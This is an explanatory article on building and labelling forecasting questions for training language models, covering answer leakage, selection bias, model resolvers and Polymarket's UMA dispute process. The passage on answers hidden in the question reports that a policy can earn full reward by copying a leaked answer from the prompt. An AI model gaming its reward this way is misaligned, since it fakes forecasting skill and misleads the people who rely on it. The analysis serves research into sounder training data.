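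A stronger question-writing model produces usable questions from a larger share of articles. For their validation set, the team used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which cost about ten times as much, and got 207 usable questions from 500 articles (41%, compared with 21% for the training set). Each usable question therefore cost roughly five times as much, which is affordable for 207 questions but hard to justify for 52,183.

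To check the finished set, the team gave Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. This confirms that the articles contain the answers, but it doesn't test whether the articles are right or whether anyone could sensibly have asked the questions before the events.

FutureSearch's pipeline instead wrote questions about future events. It ran between 27 September and 2 October 2025, and the events were due between 15 October and the end of the year. The questions were meant for testing forecasters, not training them, so more work could go into each one. The pipeline started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had a model with web access propose several rough questions for each. The model needed web access because models without it invented sources and asked about plans that had already changed, such as a 2025 space launch that had moved to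 2026. Another agent then turned each rough question into a full one with resolution criteria, for a total of 14,073.

Separate agents checked each question for three properties:

- Quality: more research should lead to a better forecast. A coin toss fails this test, and so does a stock price, because option prices already give a forecast that is hard to beat.
- Ambiguity: terms, dates and thresholds must be explicit, and ten people who read the source should broadly agree on the outcome.
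- Resolvability: the source must be free to access and almost certain to exist at the deadline. The checking agent has to open it and try to read the current value.

A question had to get the top grade on all three checks. After this filter and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%. Separating the checks makes sense because a clear question can still be hard for a model to settle. Some of these hard questions passed anyway. One was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The terms are clear and the list is public, but it is in a searchable database, which web agents handle poorly, and the Gemini agents that resolved the question got it wrong.

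Outside experts rated 149 of the questions. The paper lists 122 as accepted, 25 as decidable but trivial or uninteresting, and 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, which adds up to 159. The 122 is almost certainly a misprint for 112, since 112 out of 149 matches the reported acceptance rate of 75.2%.

On that reading, the experts considered 8% of the questions seriously flawed, while the later check found only 3% undecidable. The samples are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but we should also expect one because a flaw in the wording matters only if the outcome is one that the wording doesn't clearly cover. If Zelenskyy had worn military clothes through June, or a three-piece suit with a tie, nobody would have needed a definition of a suit. This may be part of why Wen and colleagues found that models could barely predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would follow.

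### Answers hidden in the question

A question can be decidable and still be useless for training because it contains its own answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its questions from finished articles, and although its instructions prohibited revealing the answer, more than 40% of the selected questions contained it word for word. In the Ukrainian example, a careless background line might have mentioned that Svyrydenko would succeed the outgoing prime minister. A policy can earn the full reward on such a question by copying the name from the prompt.

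The checking model rewrote the passages that gave away the answer, which fixed about 90% of the cases. A text search then removed the questions that still contained the exact answer, but a search for "Yulia Svyrydenko" would miss "Yuliia Svyrydenko" or "the economy minister".

Chandak and colleagues tested how much the cleaning mattered by training Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with otherwise identical settings:

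- With 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting than it had been before training.
- With 30,000 questions that had gone through the removal of leaked answers, it improved.
- With 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, it did better still, with a third of the data and training steps.

The first result probably occurred because the policy learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't work on clean test questions. The other two are harder to compare because the 10,000 fully filtered questions all came from *Forbes*, so some of their advantage could be due to the outlet rather than the filters.

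### Answers hidden in the search results

Search results can reveal the outcome even when the question doesn't. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this filter is unreliable. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars, comments and advertisements show current material next to old text.

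The ranking of search results can also reveal later events, even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. A filter that checks each page for later facts cannot detect this, because the hint lies in which pages the search engine selected.

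Filters can also distort the evidence when a publisher has updated an old article with the outcome, because they reject the whole page, including the original text. That text may have suggested the wrong outcome, as news before a surprise often does. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that never sees such text will look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

A filter can also reject pages that contain no later facts. Afifi and colleagues compared five models for this job and chose Claude Haiku, the only one that did not tend to reject valid evidence.

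Chandak and colleagues avoid live search by taking their excerpts from monthly snapshots of news sites, which nobody can update afterward. But a recent model still picks the excerpts, so it may favor subjects that became important later. Late reporting is a bigger concern. The pipeline sets the resolution date to the earlier of the article's publication date and the date the question writer proposes. If the article reports an event from two months before and the writer doesn't notice the delay, the one-month gap between the excerpts and the resolution date doesn't keep the answer out of the excerpts.

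For the test questions, the team had Grok 4.1 Fast search for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and kept only the 64% with dates late enough for the test period. The team skipped this check for the training questions because of its cost, so some of those questions probably came with excerpts that already reported the outcome.

### Questions written after the event

A question's subject can give away the answer even when its wording and the search results do not. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answers to yes-or-no questions written from them tend to be yes. These questions also tend to include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from a set that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news, which asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street in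 Detroit. Such a specific address suggests that someone did. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the set has this problem, though they call the judgment subjective. A more objective sign is that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

Dai and colleagues tried to balance the set by adding versions of the questions altered to have the opposite answer. This evens out the number of yes and no answers, but the altered questions are just as oddly specific.

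Other questions never get written. If a company closes early in 2025, it would have been reasonable in 2024 to ask a forecaster about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. Few journalists write about the revenue of a company that no longer exists, so a pipeline that starts from articles is unlikely to produce the question. A policy trained on the pipeline's questions would be trained on too few failures of this kind.

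Asking for a name instead of a yes or no removes the lean toward yes, but the question can still assume that an event will happen. Asking who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July assumes that parliament will confirm someone by then. A forecaster in June would have had to allow for a postponed or failed vote. The policy can ignore both possibilities, because the question would not have been written if the vote had not taken place.

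FutureSearch's questions were all written before the events, and many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months. Bosse and colleagues report that these almost always resolved to no, because large institutions are slow, though they give no count. A policy trained only on questions from finished news would encounter few missed deadlines, and could learn to greatly overestimate how often institutions meet their schedules.

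The remedy is to write the question from articles that predate the event, as FutureSearch does and Turtel and colleagues did in *Future-as-Label*. The answer then has to come from another source, and for some questions nobody will be able to find an answer.

### How discarded questions bias the rest

Developers usually throw such questions out, since an unreliable label is worse than none. But the discarded questions tend to be about events that didn't happen, because an event that happens tends to leave a report that a resolver can find, while one that doesn't happen often leaves nothing. Bosse and colleagues list this among the hardest cases for their resolver. Their example is whether the EU or Italy would arrange financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable, where no newspaper would report that neither had done so.

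Suppose a developer writes 1,000 questions and 300 of the events happen. The resolver can settle 95% of the yes cases and 70% of the no cases, and the developer discards the rest. That leaves 285 yes questions and 490 no questions. The share of yes answers rises from 30% to 37% (285 out of 775), even though every remaining label is correct.

If the chance of settling a question depends only on its outcome, discarding unsettled questions multiplies the odds of a yes (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Among the questions that remain, events with a true chance of 50% happen 58% of the time, and events with a true chance of 10% happen 13% of the time. A proper scoring rule rewards the policy for matching these inflated rates, so the policy learns to overestimate the chance of a yes. Testing on questions from the same pipeline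 would not reveal the error, because they share the bias.

In extreme cases, only one answer to a question can appear in a set of resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer who collects resolved questions in 2025 can include it only because the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Other questions, such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, can be settled early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that questions of this second kind made up at least 3.8% of those Halawi and colleagues had collected. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible outcome could already have been verified by the time of the test.

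Whether a filter causes this bias depends largely on the date of the information it uses. FutureSearch applied its three checks before the events, so they could not favor outcomes that later proved easy to verify. Its resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions afterward, and 29% resolved to yes. Afifi and colleagues dropped questions that the market had nearly settled, but they used the price on the forecast date, which was set before the outcome was known. By contrast, *Future-as-Label* discarded questions that its resolver could not settle confidently after the fact, which can introduce the bias. The size of that bias depends on how often the resolver could not settle questions whose true answer was yes, and how often it could not settle those whose true answer was no. Neither rate is known.

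A developer who knows those two rates can correct for them. In the example, counting each remaining question that resolved no 1.36 times restores the share of yes answers to 30%. To measure the rates, people must settle a random sample of the discarded questions, which is slow because these are the hard ones. The correction also assumes that the resolver fails to reach an answer equally often for famous and obscure events, which is unlikely.

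The resolver can also answer "no" when it finds no report that the event happened. Bosse and colleagues consider this safe for events that would be widely reported, such as a US attack on Greenland. For less publicized events, such as a cable tender or a change to a sanctions list, it replaces a missing label with one that may be wrong.

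## How a model decides what happened, and where it errs

Looking back at an event is easier than forecasting it, but a resolver still has to find evidence, check that the evidence covers the right dates and apply the resolution criteria. Many of its errors come from never finding the decisive source. Having several models vote corrects few of these errors, since the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

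### FutureSearch's resolver

FutureSearch used models to settle its 1,499 questions in January 2026, after their deadlines had passed. Bosse and colleagues gave each question to three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, and each agent searched the web separately. Two agents had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer became the outcome. If they differed, a fourth agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the outcome.

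FutureSearch told the agents to read the criteria extremely literally and to look for the source the criteria name, not just a search snippet that suggests an answer. Each agent also had to list its searches, point out the weakest step in its reasoning and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. This record makes errors easier to spot afterward, but Gemini still accepted snippets at face value, often without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

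The three Gemini agents differed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The two with the same prompt differed from each other on 70, so random variation alone changed the answer to nearly 5% of the questions. When two of the three agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time, so the tiebreaker changed only a little over 30 outcomes. Opus never saw the other 1,368 questions. If all three Gemini agents gave the same wrong answer to one of those, that answer was recorded as the outcome.

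All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The system missed two of the three undecidable questions that the hired expert found in a sample of 100. The prompt may have contributed, because the published version calls for a yes or a no, and the possibility of annulment appears only in its instructions on listing weaknesses.

Training models to search may also make them less willing to leave a question open. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model declined to answer 47% of test questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning on search tasks, that share fell to between 3% and 14%. It probably fell because such training rewards right answers and seldom includes questions that can't be answered.

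### When "not found" becomes "no"

The Gemini agents wrongly answered the question about Venezuela-related names on the US sanctions list. Google results did not show that the Treasury had added at least five names, but this was weak evidence that it hadn't, because few newspapers report individual additions.

A search that finds nothing justifies answering "no" only if it covered everything the question asks about. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and gives a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search.

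The researchers built 2,500 such pairs, keeping the question and the facts the same and changing only whether the evidence was complete. With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly concluded "no" from incomplete evidence 41% of the time, and Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 76% of the time. They made the opposite error, answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete, much less often (12% and 1% of the time, respectively).

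Better prompts helped, though not reliably. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Haiku's two error rates to 12% and 8%. Stating the rule and asking Qwen3.5-9B to check its own answer reduced its false "no" answers from 37% to 9%, but increased its false "unknown" answers from 22% to 42%.

All three models did worst when the description of a source only implied that the source was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, they recognized that it was incomplete at most 28% of the time. A resolver is usually in this position, because search results don't show that something is missing. The models tested were small and did not search for themselves, so the error rates probably don't apply to Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4.5.

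Search results that lack the page with the answer can also mislead a model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that when every document supporting the right answer was removed from the search results, every model did worse than when it had answered from memory without searching. A resolver usually can't answer from memory, because the events took place after its training data ends.

### Wrong dates and secondhand sources

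Even a resolver that finds the right page may see the wrong version of it. FutureSearch asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant program on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini opened the page in January, saw a "last updated" date within that period and gave its verdict. But the date showed only that someone had changed the page, not when any awards were added. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognized that it could not verify the answer or looked up copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

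Bosse and colleagues found that most agents also have trouble with three kinds of sources:

- databases and other pages that require filling in a form or search box
- pages that load their data only after a click
- long PDF documents that contain the needed figure somewhere inside

Agents still do well on most questions because other websites repeat the same information. The label then depends on a secondhand account, which agents sometimes misread.

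Secondhand accounts can also lead a model to stop searching too early. In another experiment, *EchoSpec* varied the number of pages repeating a claim that conflicted with the primary source. Three search agents reached the primary source in 53% to 72% of attempts when one page repeated the claim, but in only 20% to 31% when eight pages did, because the repeated claim filled the top results and the agents stopped searching.

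Agents that faced eight repetitions of a claim followed it 25% to 34% of the time when they reached the primary source, and 70% to 85% of the time when they did not. They weighed the evidence fairly well once they had it, so making a resolver search longer would help more than telling it to reason more carefully. News often repeats claims in this way, since many outlets may copy one early, mistaken report.

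### A test on 1,189 Kalshi questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how often models' answers matched the outcomes Kalshi recorded for 1,189 questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. Kota ran one web search for each question and collected excerpts from up to ten sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Three models received the same excerpts and had to answer yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

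Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The third was GPT-5 Nano according to the paper's methods section but GPT-4o according to its tables, so it is unclear which one produced the results.

Each model alone was right on 81% to 82% of the questions. A resolver that always answered "no" would have been right on 59%. A simple majority vote among the models was right on 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence was right on 83.4%. When the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer, accuracy fell to 76.1%.

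The weighted vote beat the best single model by 12 questions. Kota calls the difference statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with debate, not with a single model.

Accuracy varied much more by subject than by voting method:

| Category | Questions | Weighted vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 82.9% |
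| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 79.6% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 68.0% |

Many websites report the result of a match. A question about the price of bitcoin on a certain day depends on one figure at one time, but a web search may return forecasts or prices from other days. Kota suggests sending such questions directly to a price database. A developer who used this resolver to label training data would get mostly correct labels for sports questions, but more than two in five labels for company questions would be wrong.

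Kota sorts the errors into five types and gives an example of each of the first four:

- **Retrieval failure:** The excerpts lack the needed fact. Glen Powell hosted *Saturday Night Live* during its 51st season, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered no.
- **Temporal reasoning error:** The models misjudge how the dates of the evidence relate to the question. The S&P 500 index rose above 6,699.99 in 2025, but the sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models treated the lack of later data as a sign that the index had not risen that far.
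- **Hallucination:** A model invents a fact or misstates the question. One question was whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but one model looked for a performer named Star.
- **Shared bias:** All the models interpret the evidence in the same wrong way. The sources implied that a budget bill would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, enough for a yes. The models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.
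- **Persuasive error propagation:** During debate, a model with a wrong answer talks another out of a right one.

The Medicaid case could equally count as a retrieval failure, because the question required the bill to have become law and the excerpts did not show that it had. In all four examples the event happened and the models answered no, mostly because they found no confirmation. Kota does not report how common each type of error is or how many errors were false "no" answers, so we cannot tell from these examples how strongly the resolver was biased toward answering no.

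Requiring a yes or no answer probably made things worse, because a model with poor evidence could only lower its stated confidence. Kota recommends letting models abstain. UMA, the protocol that settles Polymarket's disputes, has an automated resolver that can already answer "Too Early".

### Why voting corrects so few errors

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.82³, or about 0.55, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18, or about 0.36. In Kota's test, the majority was right 82.9% of the time.

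The shortfall arises because the models make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Kota measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they always coincide. It was 0.53 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 between DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent.

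All three models gave the same wrong answer on 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about seven. These 114 questions make up more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors, and no method of counting votes can correct them. A perfect tiebreaker that saw only the questions on which the models disagreed would have raised accuracy to only 90.4%.

Part of the correlation comes from the test itself, because the models all read the same excerpts and so lacked the same facts. Resolvers that search separately might share fewer errors, though they would still depend on many of the same websites. FutureSearch's agents searched separately, but they were three copies of one model, which probably share more tendencies than three different models do.

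Running the same model several times mainly catches errors that vary between runs. Wen and colleagues ran five models three times each on 259 disputed Polymarket markets and compared their majority answers with UMA's final rulings. A search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the markets but matched the ruling on only 71%. DeepSeek V3.1 was about as consistent, at 88%, and matched the ruling on 90%. A model's consistency is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, to the extent that UMA's rulings were correct.

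### Debate among resolvers

In Kota's debate, the models first answered separately. Each then read the original evidence and the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could change its answer. Kota attributes the drop to 76.1% to confident but wrong models that persuaded others.

The paper's counts do not support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading one another's reasoning. Of those changes, 45 made a right answer wrong and 43 did the reverse, for a net loss of two. DeepSeek gained six right answers in the second round and finished at 76.7%, so it must have started at about 76%, compared with 82.4% when it answered alone in the main test. Nearly all of the drop happened before the debate began.

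The first round of the debate used a different prompt, which told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided". This may have made them more likely to answer no when the excerpts were incomplete, but Kota did not test the prompts separately. If the wording caused the drop, its effect was about six times that of choosing between one model and a weighted vote.

The debate itself barely changed accuracy and required a second round of computation. But Kota had told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning. A debate that let them change answers more freely could be more or less accurate.

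### Sending uncertain questions to people

Voting is more useful for identifying doubtful verdicts than for correcting them. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91:

| Vote | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% right (563 questions) | 75.4% right (415 questions) |
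| Two against one | 56.5% right (46 questions) | 58.2% right (165 questions) |

Kota proposes accepting unanimous, confident verdicts automatically and sending the rest to people. This would settle 47% of the questions, with 12 errors among the 563. Accepting every unanimous verdict would settle 82%, but accuracy would fall to 88.3%. When the models disagreed, their confidence gave no useful information.

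The 97.9% may be somewhat optimistic because Kota chose the confidence cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions. A developer would need to check the cutoff on new questions, and again after changing models, since a confidence of 0.91 may not correspond to the same accuracy in every model.

The larger obstacle for training is the number of questions left over. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, 53% of a 10,000-question training set would take people over 1,100 hours. A developer could discard those questions instead, but the remaining set would probably contain too many widely reported events, such as sports results. It could also have the wrong share of yes outcomes if the resolver is more confident about events that happened than about events that did not.

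### Why other resolvers did better

FutureSearch's resolver was wrong on roughly 5% of its questions, compared with about 17% for Kota's best method. Several differences favored FutureSearch:

- **Models:** Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 are much stronger than the models in Kota's test.
- **Evidence:** FutureSearch's agents could follow leads and run new searches, while Kota's models had only the excerpts from one search. FutureSearch's agents also worked at least two weeks after the deadlines, when later reports were available. Kota's date filter excluded such reports.
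- **Questions:** FutureSearch had kept only questions that an agent expected to be easy to settle. About 71% of them resolved to no, compared with 59% of the Kalshi questions, so an agent that wrongly leaned toward "no" would have made fewer errors on them.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. An earlier test suggests that the choice of questions matters a lot. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a single-model resolver tested only on Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Heavily traded events tend to get the most news coverage. According to Kota, the resolver used GPT-4o and was right on 89.3% of 1,660 questions and on 99.7% of those about sports. Kota also notes that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have remembered from its training data.

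*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, did well with a single model as resolver. Eight models wrote questions about near-term events related to Polymarket markets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved them using a news search service that records publication dates. Unlike Kota's models, Sonnet could mark a question as unresolvable, and it did so for 192 of 2,344 questions (8%).

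The researchers checked about 20 questions from each of the eight models and found that 96.9% of the outcomes were correct. That is close to FutureSearch's result with up to four agents, though the samples are small and the questions differ. While checking, the researchers read the resolver's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Sonnet also had to give the date each outcome became known, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, verified the dates. Both the outcome and the date were right in 92.6% of the checked cases. In training, a resolver that dates an outcome too late can cause leakage even if the outcome itself is right.

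## How model verdicts compare with human ones

Researchers measure a resolver's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's. Kota, for example, treated Kalshi's recorded outcomes as the right answers, so any mistake by Kalshi's staff could count as an error by the models. The meaning of such a comparison depends on how carefully people reached their verdicts and whether they had money at stake.

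### Staff and hired experts

According to Kota, an internal team at Kalshi checks each outcome against a source chosen in advance, such as an official statistic or a league result, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Metaculus also relies on its own staff, although its forecasters compete for points and prizes instead of betting against one another.

Staff can handle almost any kind of question. But *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that relies on them has to spend staff time on every market. Kalshi also rules on contracts it wrote itself. Its staff could be reluctant to declare one undecidable, because that means admitting a drafting mistake.

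Two platforms can also treat the same event differently. In February 2026 Kalshi called Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo ambiguous while Polymarket paid out on a disputed wager, according to an Associated Press headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page. The contracts may have had different wording, but a developer who takes labels from both has to expect such conflicts.

A developer can instead hire an expert who has no bet on the outcome. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes for an average question, which would cost about $11 at $50 an hour, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest ones. According to Kota, UMA's automated resolver costs about half a cent per verdict and is roughly 90% accurate.

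### How UMA settles Polymarket's questions

Polymarket leaves the work to outsiders. Polymarket's *Resolution* page describes the steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. A first challenge only opens a new round of proposals.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

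A disputed question takes four to six days in all. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes one that reached the final stage in December 2026, after challenges to two "Yes" proposals. The contract concerns activity in wallets attributed to bitcoin's unknown creator.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's blockchain records, so about 99% of proposals were not disputed. For most Polymarket labels, the human verdict is therefore a single proposal that nobody disputed within two hours.

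A challenger who wins the vote gains half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and one who loses forfeits $750. A challenger with no bet on the market can expect to lose money unless they are at least two-thirds sure of winning. This discourages frivolous challenges, but a wrong proposal on an obscure market may stand because nobody with enough money at stake is watching.

Many challenges are routine. Liu and colleagues found that more than half concerned proposals submitted before the specified resolution time.

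According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but this may be changing. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a system for Polymarket's newer contracts that lets administrators accept proposals only from an approved list and adjust the bond and the challenge period.

### Voters with bets and voters who follow the majority

The few questions that reach a vote include some very heavily traded ones, and many voters have bets on them. Barron's (2026) reviewed a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the outcome, and those voters always voted in line with their bets.

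*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found that only about one dispute in five had a voter with a direct stake. The two analyses may have counted different things, since a dispute does not always lead to a vote. The *Journal* also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.

Voting in line with a bet does not prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is no will tend to bet on no and vote for it. But the voting record alone doesn't show which voters are sincere and which are protecting their money. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

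Voters without bets face a different pressure, which is to predict the majority, because UMA penalizes "incorrect" votes and treats the winning answer as correct. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains that this usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to choose. However, voters may abandon the truth if a large token holder visibly commits to a wrong answer early. When *SoK* appeared, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to decide the outcome.

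An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) disputes the assumption that voters will generally converge on the right answer. In a contested case, the facts and rules may leave no obvious choice. Voters could look for the fair outcome instead, but their disagreement is often about what is fair.

DL News reported more than a year ago that a token holder had admitted to voting against their own view of a market. It also found that the winning side had at least 95% of the vote in 26 of the 30 most recent disputes at the time. If voters follow the expected majority, a lopsided result like the one on Zelenskyy's suit is weak evidence that the answer was clear.

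The process can also produce a plainly wrong outcome. One example is a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed, yet a premature "Yes" proposal survived a challenge and became the final outcome, which nobody outside the vote had the power to correct.

One proposal adds a second stage in which a trusted reviewer can identify an incorrect vote and take the money staked on it. Voters would also receive rewards for checking the evidence. In a simulation with past Polymarket and UMA data, under the main cost assumptions, the necessary reward was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets the system accepted. That is a small expense for a market worth millions, but paying it for each of 10,000 training questions would be far too expensive.

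### FutureSearch's audit

The expert who checked FutureSearch's resolver did not face the incentives of a token vote. Bosse and colleagues chose the expert's 100 questions at random, and the resolver's verdict was wrong on four:

- It recorded one yes that should have been no.
- It recorded one no that should have been yes.
- It gave a yes or no to two questions that it should have annulled.

The raw error rate is 4%, but Bosse and colleagues estimate 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They start by assuming that every possible error rate is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct verdict to the sample (5 errors in 102 verdicts instead of 4 in 100). The width of the interval matters more than this adjustment, because in a set of 10,000 questions from the same pipeline it would mean between 160 and 980 wrong labels.

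The interval also assumes that the expert was always right. The expert worked with AI assistance, so if the assistant missed the same source as the resolver, the expert and the resolver may have reached the same wrong answer, which the audit would have counted as correct. The expert could also have been wrong where they disagreed, and with only four disagreements, one such mistake would change the error count by a quarter.

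### What an annulment rate measures

The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and Bosse and colleagues used this result to estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%. They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus and conclude that their system's questions are at least as good as those written by people.

The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper gives no source for the 8% Metaculus figure and does not state which years or question types it covers. The interval for FutureSearch's own rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, also includes that figure.

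The questions also differ. FutureSearch's all closed within about three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or something unforeseen to happen. FutureSearch had discarded any question that an agent did not expect to be easy to settle, but Metaculus may accept a harder question because its subject is important.

The people who decide whether to annul a question may also apply different standards. At Metaculus, forecasters who have spent months on a question can point out an ambiguity to the staff. FutureSearch's expert worked alone, and all three annulments were for missing data rather than unclear wording.

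A low annulment rate can mean that the questions are good or that the judge answers questions it should annul. FutureSearch's resolver annulled only 0.3% of the full set of 1,499 questions. If the expert's 3% is typical, about 45 of them were undecidable, and the resolver gave a yes or no to most of those.

### Models and disputed Polymarket markets

Wen and colleagues tested models on their 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model searched the web and applied Polymarket's rules, and was told to use only information from before the final decision. In a second test, four of the models read only the rules and timestamps of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and predicted which ones would lead to a dispute.

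| Model | Matched the final outcome | Predicted disputes correctly (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 71.4% | Not tested |

The top three models differ by only four markets, so their order means little. The 89% figure is also hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of markets that resolved to "no". If most did, a resolver that always answered "no" would also score well. The ban on later information was only an instruction, so a search could still have returned an article reporting the outcome.

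Some of these outcomes may also have been settled without a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under the rules Polymarket now publishes, this sequence involves no vote, because the second proposal stands if nobody challenges it. If many of the disputes were about premature proposals, as Liu and colleagues found, the correct answer may have been easy to find once the event was over.

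Premature proposals may also explain why the models could not predict disputes, because no one can tell from a rule's text whether someone will propose an outcome too early. Wen and colleagues conclude more broadly that disputes arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation.

Claude, the best of the four, would be of little use for screening questions. It flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others. If 1% of markets lead to a dispute, fewer than 2% of the markets it flagged would be disputed, and a developer who discarded every flagged market would lose a fifth of the good questions.

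### Why agreement is not accuracy

When human verdicts may be wrong, a model's rate of agreement with them gives only a rough range for its accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with 90% of all human verdicts, and 10% of all the verdicts are wrong. If the model disagrees only with the wrong verdicts, it is always right. If it agrees with all the wrong verdicts, it is right 80% of the time. On the Ukrainian mineral deal, a resolver that correctly answered "no" would have been marked wrong.

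The right answer to some questions depends on a rule the platform added late. In 2026, a Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reports that two "No" proposals were challenged and the question went to a vote. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the market's time frame would not count. The voters then upheld "No", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. Under that note, the contract would resolve to "No" if the company sold bitcoin in May but confirmed the sale only in June. A resolver that read only the original question could reasonably answer "Yes" in that case.

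Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications of this kind in Polymarket's records. Most came after the platform had set up the question for settlement but before anyone had proposed an outcome. If a training set built from these markets keeps the original wording, the label may follow a rule that the policy was never given. If it includes the clarification, the policy may receive information from after its forecast date.

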